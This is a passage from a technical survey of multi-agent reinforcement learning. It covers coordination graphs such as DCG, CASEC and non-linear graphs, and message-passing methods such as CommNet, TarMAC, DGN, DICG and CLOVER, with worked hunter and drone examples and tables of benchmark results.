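1. Hunter 1 sends hunter 2 the values 10 for left (by catching) and 0 for right (by holding back).
2. Hunter 3 sends hunter 2 the values 0 for left (by holding back) and 6 for right (by catching).
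3. Hunter 2 adds these to its own utilities. Left gives 0 + 10 + 0 = 10 and right gives 3 + 0 + 6 = 9, so it goes left, although its own utility favours right.
4. Hunter 2 sends hunter 1 the values 10 for catching and 9 for holding back, so hunter 1 catches. It sends hunter 3 the values 9 for catching and 10 for holding back, so hunter 3 holds back.

The team earns 10, the highest total of any of its eight joint actions. Hunter 3 never communicated with hunter 1, but its decision took hunter 1's prey into account because hunter 2's message included it.

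On a graph without cycles, the messages stop changing after a number of passes equal to the length of the longest path, and the chosen actions are optimal. With cycles, a message can travel round a loop and return to its sender as if it were new information, so the messages may not converge and the chosen actions may not be optimal. Three hunters with an edge between each pair form a cycle. Böhmer and colleagues subtract the average from each message before sending it, which often makes the messages converge, and they keep the best joint action found in any pass. In a complete graph of eight agents with six actions each, one pass covers 1,008 payoffs (28 pairs of agents × 36 pairs of actions), compared with 1.7 million joint actions in an exhaustive search.

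Max-plus requires the agents, or a central controller acting for them, to exchange messages whenever they choose actions. Coordination graphs therefore do not allow the fully independent execution that is possible with VDN and QMIX.

### One payoff network for every pair

Early learning methods for coordination graphs did not scale. Kok and Vlassis (2006) stored each payoff as a table over states and actions. Castellini and colleagues (2019) replaced the tables with neural networks, but only for one-shot games and with a separate network for each edge. The *deep coordination graph* (DCG) of Böhmer and colleagues uses the same networks for all agents and edges. A shared recurrent network condenses each agent's history into a vector. One linear layer turns this vector into utilities, and another takes the vectors of two connected agents and outputs a payoff for every pair of actions. DCG adds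 one linear layer to VDN and has fewer weights than QMIX.

Sharing the payoff network raises the question of which agent to list first. Suppose the network outputs 3 for "hunter 1 catches, hunter 2 holds back" when hunter 1 comes first, and 5 for the same situation when hunter 2 comes first. The team's value would then depend on the numbering. DCG computes the payoff from both ends and takes the average:

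fᵢⱼ(aᵢ,aⱼ) = ½ [ f(aᵢ,aⱼ|hᵢ,hⱼ) + f(aⱼ,aᵢ|hⱼ,hᵢ) ].

In the example, the payoff is 4 under either numbering. The payoff for "hunter 1 holds back, hunter 2 catches" can still be different, because the two hunters have different histories.

On a complete graph, the resulting value satisfies Q(σh,σa) = Q(h,a) for any weights, which is the symmetry that the optimal values of an interchangeable team have. On a line or star, this holds only if σ also permutes the edges. Böhmer and colleagues also give the recurrent network an agent ID in their implementation, which weakens the symmetry as it does in any shared network. They note that the design could in principle work on other graphs, but they did not test this.

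Payoff outputs grow with the square of the number of actions. A StarCraft unit facing eight enemies has 13 actions, so each pair has 169 payoffs, and each training step updates only the one for the actions the pair actually took. The low-rank version of DCG replaces the table with a sum of K products,

f(aᵢ,aⱼ) = Σₖ uₖ(aᵢ) · vₖ(aⱼ),

where both factors also depend on the two histories. This takes 2 × K × 13 outputs, or 26 for K = 1. With K = 13 it can represent any payoff table, and smaller values trade precision for faster learning.

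One product is enough to represent the payoff between the two hunters. Each hunter has a utility of −2 for catching and 0 for holding back, and the payoff is 14 if both catch and 0 otherwise. The totals are −4 + 14 = 10 when both catch, −2 when one does and 0 when neither does. The payoff only has to represent the interaction, since the utilities account for the rest.

### Eight hunters and eight prey

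Böhmer and colleagues tested DCG on a 10 × 10 grid where eight agents hunt eight randomly moving prey. Each agent sees the 5 × 5 area around it and can move in four directions, stay still or try to catch an adjacent prey. A catch by two agents earns 10 and removes the prey and both agents, so the team can catch at most four prey, for a return of 40. An attempt by a single agent brings a penalty p. Only p changes between versions, so the experiment isolates relative overgeneralisation well.

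With no penalty (p = 0), VDN did as well as DCG on a complete graph. VDN's results became less reliable as the penalty grew, and it failed completely at p = −1.5 and beyond, while DCG still converged to the best possible return. At p = −2, QMIX and independent Q-learners also ended with a return of 0, the return of a team that never tries to catch anything.

Three other methods could represent the joint values but learned much more slowly. QTRAN learns one value for the team's joint action, and another method approximates that value with a low-rank product. The third is a coordination graph. Each of its utility and payoff functions has separate weights and takes a summary of every agent's history as input. Because this method differs from DCG in both parameter sharing and inputs, Böhmer and colleagues also trained DCG without parameter sharing, and it too learned slowly.

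This is the clearest evidence that sharing makes the richer value function learnable. Without sharing, the 28 payoff functions have 28 × 36 = 1,008 outputs, and each function is trained on "both catch" only when its own two agents try it. With sharing, there are 36 outputs, and a successful catch by any pair trains the payoff for all pairs. VDN also shares its weights but still fails, so sharing helps only if the value function can represent the solution.

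The shape of the graph also affected reliability. At p = −2, every run with a complete graph succeeded. With a cycle, line or star, some runs found near-optimal policies and others ended at 0. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs, the early successful catches were made by agents with no edge between them. A line connects only 7 of the 28 pairs of hunters. If the hunters stop trying to catch before a connected pair succeeds, the payoff network never trains on a positive example. All low-rank versions, including K = 1, learned faster than the full table.

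In a second task, one agent could catch a prey alone, but a coin toss at each step decided whether a catch earned 1 or −1. An indicator in a random corner of the grid showed the result, but only nearby agents could see it. DCG came close to the best possible return, while QTRAN, QMIX, VDN and independent learners did much worse. DCG's advantage here is that agents can share information. Each payoff depends on both agents' histories, so one agent can watch the indicator while its neighbours hunt. VDN agents can't share information this way, so the best they can do is herd prey towards the indicator.

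On StarCraft, the edges brought no clear gain. The full payoff table performed poorly, so Böhmer and colleagues used the rank-1 version on six maps. DCG and VDN performed about equally on almost all of them. Adding a term that depends on the global state during training helped both methods on many maps. With this term, DCG beat QMIX on MMM2 and learned faster on an easy map with 32 enemy Banelings, but QMIX did better on 3s vs 5z. Böhmer and colleagues conclude that SMAC probably doesn't suffer much from relative overgeneralisation. A plausible reason, given in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is that one unit's action in a single step has little effect on the outcome of a battle. StarCraft results are therefore weak evidence of how well a method handles rewards that require joint action.

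### Richer mixing without a graph

Newer factorisation methods have not solved the problem. Tao and colleagues tested several on an eight-agent hunting task with penalties of 0, −2 and −5. All did well without a penalty, but as the penalty grew, the existing methods learned to avoid catching prey and their returns fell to about 0. Only WQMIX, which gives less weight to errors on joint actions that look inferior, did adequately at the moderate penalty of −2.

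Their explanation is that the training objective of these methods depends on the joint action that currently looks best, so training can settle on an action that continues to look best because training already favors it. QPLEX can represent any joint value but has several of these fixed points. In WQMIX, the best joint action is sometimes not a fixed point. In ResQ, another method with an unrestricted value function, the best joint action is the only fixed point, but training can drift away after reaching it.

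Tao and colleagues propose choosing the joint action in several rounds. In one of their examples, two agents have three actions each and the payoffs are:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Action 2 | −12 | 3 | 0 |
| Action 3 | −12 | 0 | 5 |

The row averages are −5.3, −3 and −2.3, so in the first round a simple factorisation leads both agents to choose action 3, which earns 5. The second round subtracts 5 from every payoff and replaces negative results with zero. Only the payoff of 8 remains positive, at 3, so both agents now choose action 1. The procedure stops when a round brings no improvement. In the hunting task it did best at every penalty at which the other methods failed. Like max-plus, it needs more than local information, because each agent's choice depends on the team's joint action in the previous round.

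### Choosing the edges

A complete graph of 100 agents has 4,950 edges, so several methods try to keep only the useful ones. *Context-Aware Sparse Deep Coordination Graphs* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) introduces CASEC, which scores each edge by how much one agent's payoff varies with the other's action. For each action of agent i, CASEC computes the variance of fᵢⱼ over agent j's actions, and the largest variance is the edge's score. In the two-hunter table, the payoffs for catching are 10 and −2 (variance 36) and those for holding back are −2 and 0 (variance 1), so the score is 36. If the partner's action made no difference, the score would be 0. Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that removing an edge leaves max-plus's choices unchanged, and the bound rises as the score falls.

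Wang and colleagues tested CASEC on MACO, a set of six coordination tasks they assembled. It cut messages by 30% to 90%, depending on the task. In Sensor, 15 sensors must scan moving targets together, and CASEC did better than DCG with a tenth of the edges. Removing edges from the trained DCG did not change its performance on this task, so its payoffs had no useful effect on its choices. Wang and colleagues suspect that one shared network could not represent the payoffs of so many pairs accurately enough, which would be a drawback of parameter sharing. DCG did better than CASEC in Hallway, where groups of agents must reach a goal at the same moment without seeing one another.

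CASEC also beat DCG by a wide margin on two StarCraft maps, but most of that gap came from CASEC's output layer, which uses learned descriptions of the actions in place of the low-rank table. When Wang and colleagues gave DCG's complete graph the same descriptions, it caught up after 5 million steps. CASEC's graphs can contain cycles, so its action choices may be suboptimal.

More recent methods learn groups as well as edges. *Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 64-agent battle in which the learned groups matched the flanks of the battlefield, with many edges within groups and few between them. According to *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (2026), nearly all graph-based methods still rely on a graph specified by a designer, built from a simple rule such as distance, or learned entirely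 from the agents' own experience.

### When pairs are not enough

Some rewards depend on more than two agents at once. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs*, give an example with four interchangeable players who each choose A or B, where the reward depends only on how many choose B. If k players choose B, there are k(k−1)/2 pairs with two Bs, k(4−k) mixed pairs and (4−k)(3−k)/2 pairs with two As. The total of all utilities and payoffs is therefore at most a quadratic function of k. In a quadratic function, the gap between successive values always changes by the same amount. In this game, the gaps are −0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 7.7, so no coordination graph with pairwise payoffs can match the rewards. The table shows the rewards and the values that two methods learned:

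| Players choosing B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 8 |
| DCG | 1.32 | −0.89 | −0.77 | 1.41 | 5.89 |
| Non-linear graph | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 8.02 |

The gaps between DCG's values grow by 2.33, 2.06 and 2.30, so DCG learned something very close to a quadratic function. An earlier move decided whether the players entered this game or took a guaranteed reward of 7. Because of its error, DCG underestimated the game and took the 7, while the non-linear graph entered the game and got 8.

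The non-linear graph feeds utilities and payoffs into a small mixing network instead of adding them. Max-plus works only for sums, but the network is linear on each of a finite number of pieces because it uses LeakyReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a small slope and leave positive ones unchanged. Kang and colleagues run max-plus once per piece and keep the best result. They prove that this finds the best joint action whenever max-plus is exact, provided the weights after the first layer are non-negative. A network with m hidden units can have up to 2^m pieces, so three units need up to 8 runs and ten need up to 1,024. A faster version moves from piece to piece until the solution stops changing, and cut the running time by 50% to 65%.

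Payoffs for groups of three would be a more direct remedy, but with 13 actions each group would have 2,197 outputs.

### How the successors compare

*Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2025) provides the most complete recent comparison. Their method, DMCG, keeps DCG's payoffs on a complete graph but first lets the agents exchange information through learned graphs. They ran each method four times on four MACO tasks. In Gather, five agents must all go to the same one of three goals. In Disperse, twelve agents must staff hospitals whose needs change. In Pursuit, ten hunters chase five prey, and the penalty for a lone attempt equals the reward for a catch. Scores are win rates for Gather and Hallway and the number of prey caught for Pursuit. For Disperse, scores closer to zero are better. Training time in hours is in brackets.

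| Method | Gather | Disperse | Pursuit | Hallway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCG | 78% (1.5) | −2.0 (5) | 4.4 (12) | 98% (14) |
| CASEC | 67% (5) | −1.8 (1.5) | 3.5 (4) | 5% (5) |
| Non-linear graph | 99% (6) | −2.2 (4) | 3 (7) | 65% (5) |
| DMCG | 98% (9) | −1.4 (15) | 4.6 (24) | 99% (30) |
| DICG (learned attention graph) | 97% (2.5) | −0.4 (1) | 0 (8) | 82% (3) |
| GACG (learned groups) | 83% (3) | −1.0 (2) | 0 (3) | 2% (3) |
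| VAST (sub-teams) | 85% (2) | −3.0 (1) | 0 (1) | 0% (2) |

In Pursuit, the task closest to the two hunters, all four methods with explicit payoffs for pairs caught prey, while the three that rely on exchanged information or groups caught none. Better information about teammates doesn't seem to replace a value for the joint action when lone attempts are penalized. Where miscoordination is less of a problem, as in Disperse, DICG did best and trained fastest.

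DCG has also compared well with its successors. DMCG took about twice as long to train and improved on DCG by only 0.2 prey in Pursuit and one percentage point in Hallway, although its gain in Gather was large. The non-linear graph did worse than DCG in Pursuit, whereas Kang and colleagues had found it generally better there. The baselines ran with their standard settings, so some might improve with tuning.

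Gupta, Hare and colleagues also tested sparser starting points for DMCG's learned graphs on Gather. Lines, stars, cycles and similar shapes all gave lower win rates than complete graphs, and doubling the message passes from 8 to 16 did not help.

*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) also applies coordination graphs to Cooperative Navigation, the task with the three drones. It trains one network for all pairs, with one set of outputs for covering landmarks and another for avoiding collisions. A multiplier sets how much collisions count when the agents choose actions, so the team can become more cautious without retraining. The table shows the percentage of landmarks covered at the end of an episode, at each method's best setting.

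| Agents | Independent Q-learning | QMIX | MAPPO | DCG | Amaya-Corredor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.6 | 7.8 | 10.9 | 24.2 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 17.2 | 4.7 | 10.6 | 24.7 | 38.9 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 2.9 | 7.2 | 24.2 | 34.8 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 0.9 | 17.4 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

Both methods with coordination graphs covered more landmarks than the others, but the results come from only two runs each, and QMIX's very low scores suggest that the baselines may have been poorly tuned. Since both DCG and the method in the last column use a graph, the gap between the last two columns more likely comes from the reward. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues reward each pair for the coverage that would be lost without each of its two agents, while DCG has to learn from the team's reward which pairs contributed.

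Pairwise payoffs can only approximate this task because the distance from a landmark to its nearest drone depends on all the drones. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge that with three or more agents, their pair rewards do not add up to the team's reward. Their error bound has one term for splitting the value into overlapping pairs, one for mistakes in max-plus, and one for limited data. The max-plus term vanishes on graphs without cycles. Adding edges can reduce the error from splitting the value, but it creates more cycles, which can increase the max-plus error.

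## Message passing between agents

A coordination graph gives each connected pair of agents a payoff and searches for the joint action with the highest total payoff. A *message-passing network*, the most common kind of graph neural network, also treats agents as nodes. The agents send learned vectors along the edges, and each agent then chooses its own action from its observation and the messages it has received. For example, a drone can respond to a landmark that only a teammate can see, which parameter sharing alone does not allow.

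### One round, step by step

Let N(i) be the set of agents that can send messages to agent i, such as the drones within radio range. All agents share an encoder e, a message function M, an update function U and an output function q, which are usually small neural networks. At each time step, agent i turns its observation into a vector, hᵢ = e(oᵢ). The team then repeats these steps:

1. Each neighbour j sends agent i the message M(hⱼ).
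2. Agent i adds up the messages: cᵢ = Σ_{j∈N(i)} M(hⱼ).
3. Agent i updates its vector: hᵢ ← U(hᵢ, cᵢ).

One pass through the steps is a *round*, or one layer of the network. After the last round, q(hᵢ) gives the agent's action probabilities or action values. According to *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (2026), most graph neural networks fit this scheme. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) applies it to teams of language-model agents and uses a recurrent unit as U.

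Suppose the three drones stand in a row and each radio reaches only as far as the next drone. Each drone's vector is a single number, which it sends as its message. To update, a drone adds the sum of the messages it receives to its own number.

| | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| After round 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| After round 2 | 12 | 14 | 9 |

Each round of message passing carries information one edge further, so drone 1 can affect drone 3 even though they have no direct link. If drone 1 had started with 1 instead of 5, drone 3 would have finished with 5 instead of 9.

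### Why the numbering does not matter

We renumber the drones so that drone i becomes drone σ(i), and write h̃ for the vectors under the new numbering. We claim that h̃_σ(i) = hᵢ after every round.

Before the first round, drone σ(i) has the observation oᵢ, so h̃_σ(i) = e(oᵢ) = hᵢ. Now suppose the claim holds after some round. Radio links connect drones and not numbers, so the neighbours of σ(i) are the drones σ(j) with j in N(i). Their messages add up to

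Σ_{j∈N(i)} M(h̃_σ(j)) = Σ_{j∈N(i)} M(hⱼ) = cᵢ,

and the update gives U(h̃_σ(i), cᵢ) = U(hᵢ, cᵢ). The claim therefore holds after the next round too. Since all drones use the same q, renumbering the drones only renumbers the outputs, whatever the weights are.

The proof requires messages to be combined by a sum or another operation that ignores their order. Morris, Barrett and Pretorius (2022), in *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that two early designs, BiCNet and ATOC, fail this condition because they combine messages with a recurrent network. The links must also be reordered together with the drones' observations. If only the observations are reordered, the guarantee covers only permutations that preserve the graph, which in the row of drones means swapping drones 1 and 3. If observations listed teammates by index, the encoder's output would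 again depend on the numbering. The layer also does not enforce rotational symmetry, which would require messages of a special form.

The drones can run the network themselves. Each one stores a copy of the four functions, and in each round it needs only its own vector and its neighbours' messages. Paulos and colleagues trained such a network as a whole to imitate a central expert, then split it into the parts that the individual robots run, connected by messages. The drones still do not act fully independently, because their radios have to work at every step.

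### Features instead of payoffs

Max-plus messages also travel along a graph, but each one contains a payoff total for each of the recipient's actions and is updated by maximisation. A learned message is a vector of any length that gets its meaning in training. Learned message passing runs for a number of rounds fixed in advance, and no theorem relates its result to the best joint action.

In the table, drone 3's final value of 9 includes its own starting value of 2 twice, because drone 2 added that value to its own number and sent the sum back. A max-plus message leaves out whatever the recipient itself sent, but learned message passing usually doesn't, so training has to find weights that cope with the repetition.

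After exchanging messages, each agent still picks its action separately. Two hunters can both learn from their messages that a prey is cornered, but neither has separate values for "both catch" and "only I catch". Better information therefore does not by itself remove relative overgeneralisation.

### CommNet: everyone broadcasts

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced CommNet. Every agent broadcasts its vector to all the others in each round, and each receives the average of the other vectors:

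hᵢ' = f( hᵢ, (1/(n−1)) Σ_{j≠i} hⱼ ).

When f is a single linear layer, this is almost the same as the layer in the later PIC critic, but here the agents use it to choose actions. Because the messages are continuous, gradients can flow during training from the receiver's action back through the message to the sender's network, so nobody has to design a protocol.

In the first test of CommNet, five agents drawn at random from a pool of 500 each had to pull one of five levers, knowing only their own ID. The reward was proportional to the number of different levers pulled. CommNet reached 94% of the maximum with reinforcement learning, against 59% for agents that did not communicate. Choosing at random would earn 67%, so the comparison slightly exaggerates CommNet's advantage.

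The second CommNet task, traffic junction, became a standard benchmark. Cars follow fixed routes through a crossing, see only the 3 × 3 squares around them, and can drive or brake. An episode fails if any cars collide. With feed-forward networks, CommNet failed in 2.2% of episodes, compared with 20.6% for independent cars and 12.5% for one fully connected network that controlled all the cars. On a harder map with four junctions, the failure rates were 22.5% for CommNet, 21.1% for a version in which cars sent messages only to nearby cars, and 26.9% for independent cars. These gaps are about as large as the variation between runs.

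Most message vectors on the junction task were close to zero. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest this is because the agents share a channel, and their messages interfere with one another if all agents transmit at once.

### TarMAC: receivers weigh the messages

An average gives every message the same weight. *TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018) keeps the broadcast but replaces the average with attention. Each agent sends a signature, which describes the agents the message is meant for, and a value, which holds the content. At the next time step, each receiver computes a query from its own state and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose signatures match the query. A robot searching for a blue target can thus give most of the weight to the message from a teammate that is moving past something blue.

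Attention helped when agents needed different information. When four agents on a 50 × 50 grid all had to find red, they succeeded in 89.5% of episodes with either attention or plain averaging. When their targets were red, red, green and blue, they succeeded in 85.8% of episodes with attention, 82.4% with averaging and 69.1% without communication.

On the hard traffic junction, a second round of messages raised the success rate more than attention did. CommNet succeeded in 78.9% of episodes, TarMAC with one round in 84.6%, and TarMAC with two rounds in 97.1%. More rounds did not raise the success rate further.

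Later work had trouble reproducing TarMAC's strong results. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that TarMAC performed poorly or failed to train in some experiments, and that a version scoring each message independently worked better. In Morris and colleagues' tests on a medium-sized junction, where cars could communicate only with others within three squares, TarMAC succeeded in 6% of episodes.

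### DGN: neighbours only, over several hops

*Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Dun and colleagues, 2018) limited communication to neighbours. In its method, DGN, each agent exchanges vectors with three neighbours. Eight attention heads, each with its own weights, pool these vectors with the agent's own, and a small network combines the results. After two rounds, each agent has information from its neighbours' neighbours. The output network receives the agent's first encoding and its vectors from both rounds. A penalty during training discourages each agent's attention weights from changing abruptly between time steps.

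In the main test, 20 agents fought 12 stronger enemies on a 30 × 30 grid. Each agent earned its own reward for hits, so this was not strictly a team task. Every method shared parameters across agents and used networks of similar size.

| Method | Kills | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| DGN | 220 | 97 |
| DGN without the penalty on changing attention | 208 | 101 |
| DGN with averaging instead of attention, and no penalty | 121 | 84 |
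| Mean-field Q-learning (uses neighbours' average action) | 193 | 92 |
| CommNet | 7 | 27 |

In the table, attention accounts for 87 of the kills and the penalty for 12. The version with averaging still far outperformed CommNet, which averages over the whole team. Jiang and colleagues attribute this advantage to the step-by-step widening of each agent's view. CommNet agents mostly gathered in a corner to avoid attack, so part of the gap reflects a poor strategy they never abandoned.

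### DICG: the network learns the links

DGN links agents by distance or another rule, whereas *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (DICG; Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses attention to set the links. Every agent's encoding attends to every other's, and the weights form an n × n matrix A, which acts as a graph with soft edges. Each round of message passing computes H' = σ(A·H·W), where the rows of H are the agents' vectors, W is a shared weight matrix and σ is a ReLU-like function. Despite its name, DICG has no payoffs and does not maximise over joint actions.

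Li and colleagues used this module in two ways. In DICG-CE, the agents exchange vectors while acting. In DICG-DE, only the critic contains the module, so the agents need no communication after training. The critic's version was often the better one:

| Method | SMAC 8m vs 9m | SMAC 3s vs 5z | Traffic junction, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICG-DE (messages in the critic only) | 87% | 99% | 82% |
| DICG-CE (messages while acting) | 72% | 96% | 23% |
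| Independent actors, ordinary central critic | 65% | 94% | 69% |
| One actor with all observations joined | 42% | 0% | 0% |

On the hard junction, agents that communicated while acting did much worse than agents that did not. DICG-DE's success rate there fell from 82% to 72% when equal weights replaced the learned ones, and to 70% when an ordinary network replaced the graph layers. Nearly all of its gain over the ordinary critic therefore depended on having both parts.

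DICG also did best on Böhmer and colleagues' hunting task with penalties for lone attempts, where Li and colleagues report that it overcame relative overgeneralisation. Its attention weights shifted towards more distant teammates as the penalty grew. However, DICG later failed in Pursuit, which suggests that message passing is less dependable than an explicit payoff for a pair of agents, even if it can make joint hunting easier to discover.

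### Mixing values over wireless links

Most of this work assumes that every message arrives. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Krishnamachari, 2026) simulates a radio channel on which distance, obstacles and simultaneous transmissions cause losses. In its method, CLOVER, each agent chooses a move and whether to transmit. Messages that get through arrive before the next decision, and the receiver passes each one through a small network and adds up the results.

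CLOVER also uses the graph of delivered messages in training. As in QMIX, the team value never decreases when an agent's action value rises, but CLOVER's mixer is itself a message-passing network. Each node starts with one agent's action value. The network passes these values along the links that delivered messages, then sums over the nodes to get the team's embedding. Unlike QMIX's mixer, CLOVER's is permutation invariant.

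A mixer that takes the communication graph as input can combine the agents' values differently depending on which messages arrived. Suppose the right team value is Q₂ if agent 1's message to agent 2 was lost and Q₁ + Q₂ if it arrived. With Q₁ = 1 and Q₂ = 0, the right value is 0 if the message was lost and 1 if it arrived, but a mixer without the graph as input has to give the same value in both cases.

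On a 10 × 10 grid with a barrier, four predators had to find a stationary prey. The number of steps needed, over five runs, was:

| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| CLOVER | 19.7 |
| CLOVER with QMIX's mixer | 21.4 |
| QMIX without communication | 25.0 |
| TarMAC with QMIX | 43.0 |

The graph-based mixer accounts for only 1.7 of the 5.3 steps that CLOVER saves over QMIX, although Hu and Krishnamachari treat it as the main source of improvement. The rest comes from the agents' side, including the messages and the choice of when to send them. The mixer comparison also changes two things at once, since QMIX's mixer ignores the graph and depends on the agents' order. In a tree-felling task with five agents, the graph-based mixer raised the return from −10.1 to −8.6. TarMAC's result suggests that unreliable messages can be worse than none. All the teams had three to five agents, so the results do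 not show how the method behaves in a large team on a crowded channel.

### What message passing cannot tell apart

The symmetry that makes these networks independent of numbering also prevents them from distinguishing some different graphs. *Colour refinement*, also known as the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test or 1-WL, makes this limit precise. Every node starts with a colour representing its observation. In each round, two nodes keep the same colour only if they had the same colour before and their neighbours' colours match, counting repeats. The test distinguishes two graphs only if they have different numbers of nodes of some colour at some point.

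Suppose six drones have identical observations, and their radio links form either one ring of six or two separate triangles. If every drone starts white and is repeatedly recoloured according to its own colour and its neighbours' colours, all six stay the same colour in both arrangements, because each has two neighbours that match it. The same happens in a message-passing network. Every drone starts with the same vector h, receives the summed messages 2M(h) and updates to U(h, 2M(h)), so the vectors are identical across drones and arrangements after every round. No drone can determine whether its group has three members or six, and summing all six vectors at the end gives the same total for both arrangements.

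Morris and colleagues carry this result over from graph theory to multi-agent communication, showing that no standard message-passing network can give different outputs for two graphs that colour refinement cannot separate. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) shows that a network that sums suitable embeddings of the neighbours' vectors reaches this limit, separating every pair of graphs that colour refinement can.

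Other ways of pooling fall short of this limit. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) explains that an average loses the number of neighbours and a maximum loses repeats. For example, CommNet's average is the same for a drone that hears from one teammate over a covered landmark and one over an uncovered landmark as for a drone that hears from two of each. The choice of pooling can matter in practice. In Hu and Krishnamachari's tests, predators whose encoders summed the embedded messages needed 18.7 steps, compared with 21.2 with an average and 24.0 with a fixed-order list.

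More powerful versions of the test colour groups of k nodes instead of single nodes, and some networks match their power. The number of groups grows as nᵏ, so with 100 agents and groups of three, a network would have to process a million triples in every round. In many tasks, the limit of the single-node test doesn't matter, because the agents' observations already differ. If each of the six drones knew its own position, they would start with six different colours, and colour refinement could tell the ring from the triangles.

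### Box Pushing: adding noise or IDs

Making the agents' inputs different gets past the limit with less computation. If each of the six drones adds a random number to its observation, then after two rounds a drone in a triangle can have received three different numbers, counting its own, while a drone in the ring can have received five. Morris and colleagues prove that with random inputs or unique IDs, a message-passing network can approximate any equivariant function on graphs of a given maximum size. Unlike fixed IDs, random numbers also keep the agents interchangeable on average, since every agent draws from the same distribution.

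The Box Pushing task tests the limits of message passing. Ten robots work on a 12 × 12 site that contains either one large box or two small ones. Four attached robots can move a small box by pushing in the same direction, but a large box takes eight robots that all use a stronger push. Attached robots cannot see their surroundings and can communicate only with the robots next to them. Colour refinement can't tell the communication graphs of the two cases apart, so the robots can't work out from messages alone which push to use.

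The table shows the percentage of boxes cleared, averaged over ten runs, and the success rate on the medium traffic junction, averaged over five runs. In the noise columns, random numbers made up 25% of the observations. IC3Net is a version of CommNet whose agents first decide whether to broadcast, and MAGIC learns which agents should communicate.

| Method | Boxes: plain | Boxes: IDs | Boxes: noise | Junction: plain | Junction: IDs | Junction: noise |
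|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGN | 60.3 | 75.6 | 95.7 | 100 | 100 | 61.9 |
| CommNet | 78.6 | 82.9 | 79.5 | 76.1 | 79.3 | 61.4 |
| IC3Net | 49.0 | 61.7 | 67.6 | 97.1 | 80.4 | 85.5 |
| MAGIC | 95.8 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 55.1 | 52.6 | 40.0 |
| TarMAC | 62.9 | 57.8 | 67.9 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| TarMAC + IC3Net | 55.8 | 59.6 | 64.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 | 96.2 |

Noise improved every method on Box Pushing, but only DGN's gain is clearly larger than the uncertainty in the results. DGN is also the only method here whose agents have no recurrent memory. Morris and colleagues note that a policy with memory can solve the task without recognising the box, by alternating ordinary and strong pushes. MAGIC cleared 96% of the boxes with no additions. The test therefore shows that the limit can matter for agents without memory, but it is weaker evidence about agents with memory.

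On the standard benchmarks, adding IDs or noise improved results little and sometimes made them worse. IDs mostly left results unchanged; the main exception was IC3Net on the medium junction. Noise slowed learning, especially where rewards were rare. In a predator-prey task, CommNet's success rate fell from 88% to 48% with 25% noise and to 19% with 75% noise. On the medium junction, DGN's success rate fell from 100% to 6% with 75% noise. These scores are the best from each run's periodic evaluations, so they don't show any later decline.

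### The price of communication

Agents can save bandwidth by sending messages to fewer recipients or by making them shorter. If 100 agents all send to one another, each round involves 9,900 deliveries, compared with 300 if each has three neighbours, as in DGN. On the hard traffic junction, TarMAC did almost as well with messages of one number as with 64. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that discrete symbols from a small vocabulary performed comparably to continuous vectors. Paulos and colleagues limited the number of bits in each message, and performance fell gradually.

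Agents can also send messages less often. CLOVER's agents learned to transmit about 65% of the time and performed about as well as agents that always transmitted. *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes G2ANet, which first decides whether to keep each link and then weights the messages on the remaining links.

On theoretical grounds, Morris and colleagues recommend that message length times the number of rounds grow with the square of the team size, so that the network can distinguish graphs in general. If the constant is one, four rounds would need messages of 25 numbers for ten agents and 2,500 for a hundred. The success of one-number messages suggests that common tasks need far less than this worst case.

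Agents that exchange several rounds of messages before each action must wait for every round to finish. TarMAC and CLOVER avoid some of this waiting by using messages from the previous time step, so their agents act on slightly outdated information.

Too many rounds of message passing can make the agents' vectors alike, a problem called over-smoothing. Suppose that in each round, each of the three drones in a row replaces its number with the average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. Starting from 5, 0 and 2, the gap between the largest and smallest falls from 5 to 1.5, then 0.75, then 0.375, and all three numbers approach 2. Morris and colleagues cite a result by Oono and Suzuki that, under certain conditions, the outputs of a very deep network retain only how many neighbours each node has and which connected group it belongs to. DGN preserves what is specific to each agent by feeding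 every round's vectors to the output network, and DICG does so by adding the original encoding back at the end.

A poor choice of links between agents can cancel the benefit of message passing. In a food-gathering task, DGN improved as Jiang and colleagues raised the number of neighbours from one to three, but with four it did no better than with one. Links that change quickly also make training harder, because the next state's value then depends on a different graph from the current state's value. Jiang and colleagues keep the graph fixed across each pair of successive steps when they compute the training error. This sped up learning, but the network trains on links that may no longer exist.

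## When identical agents must act differently

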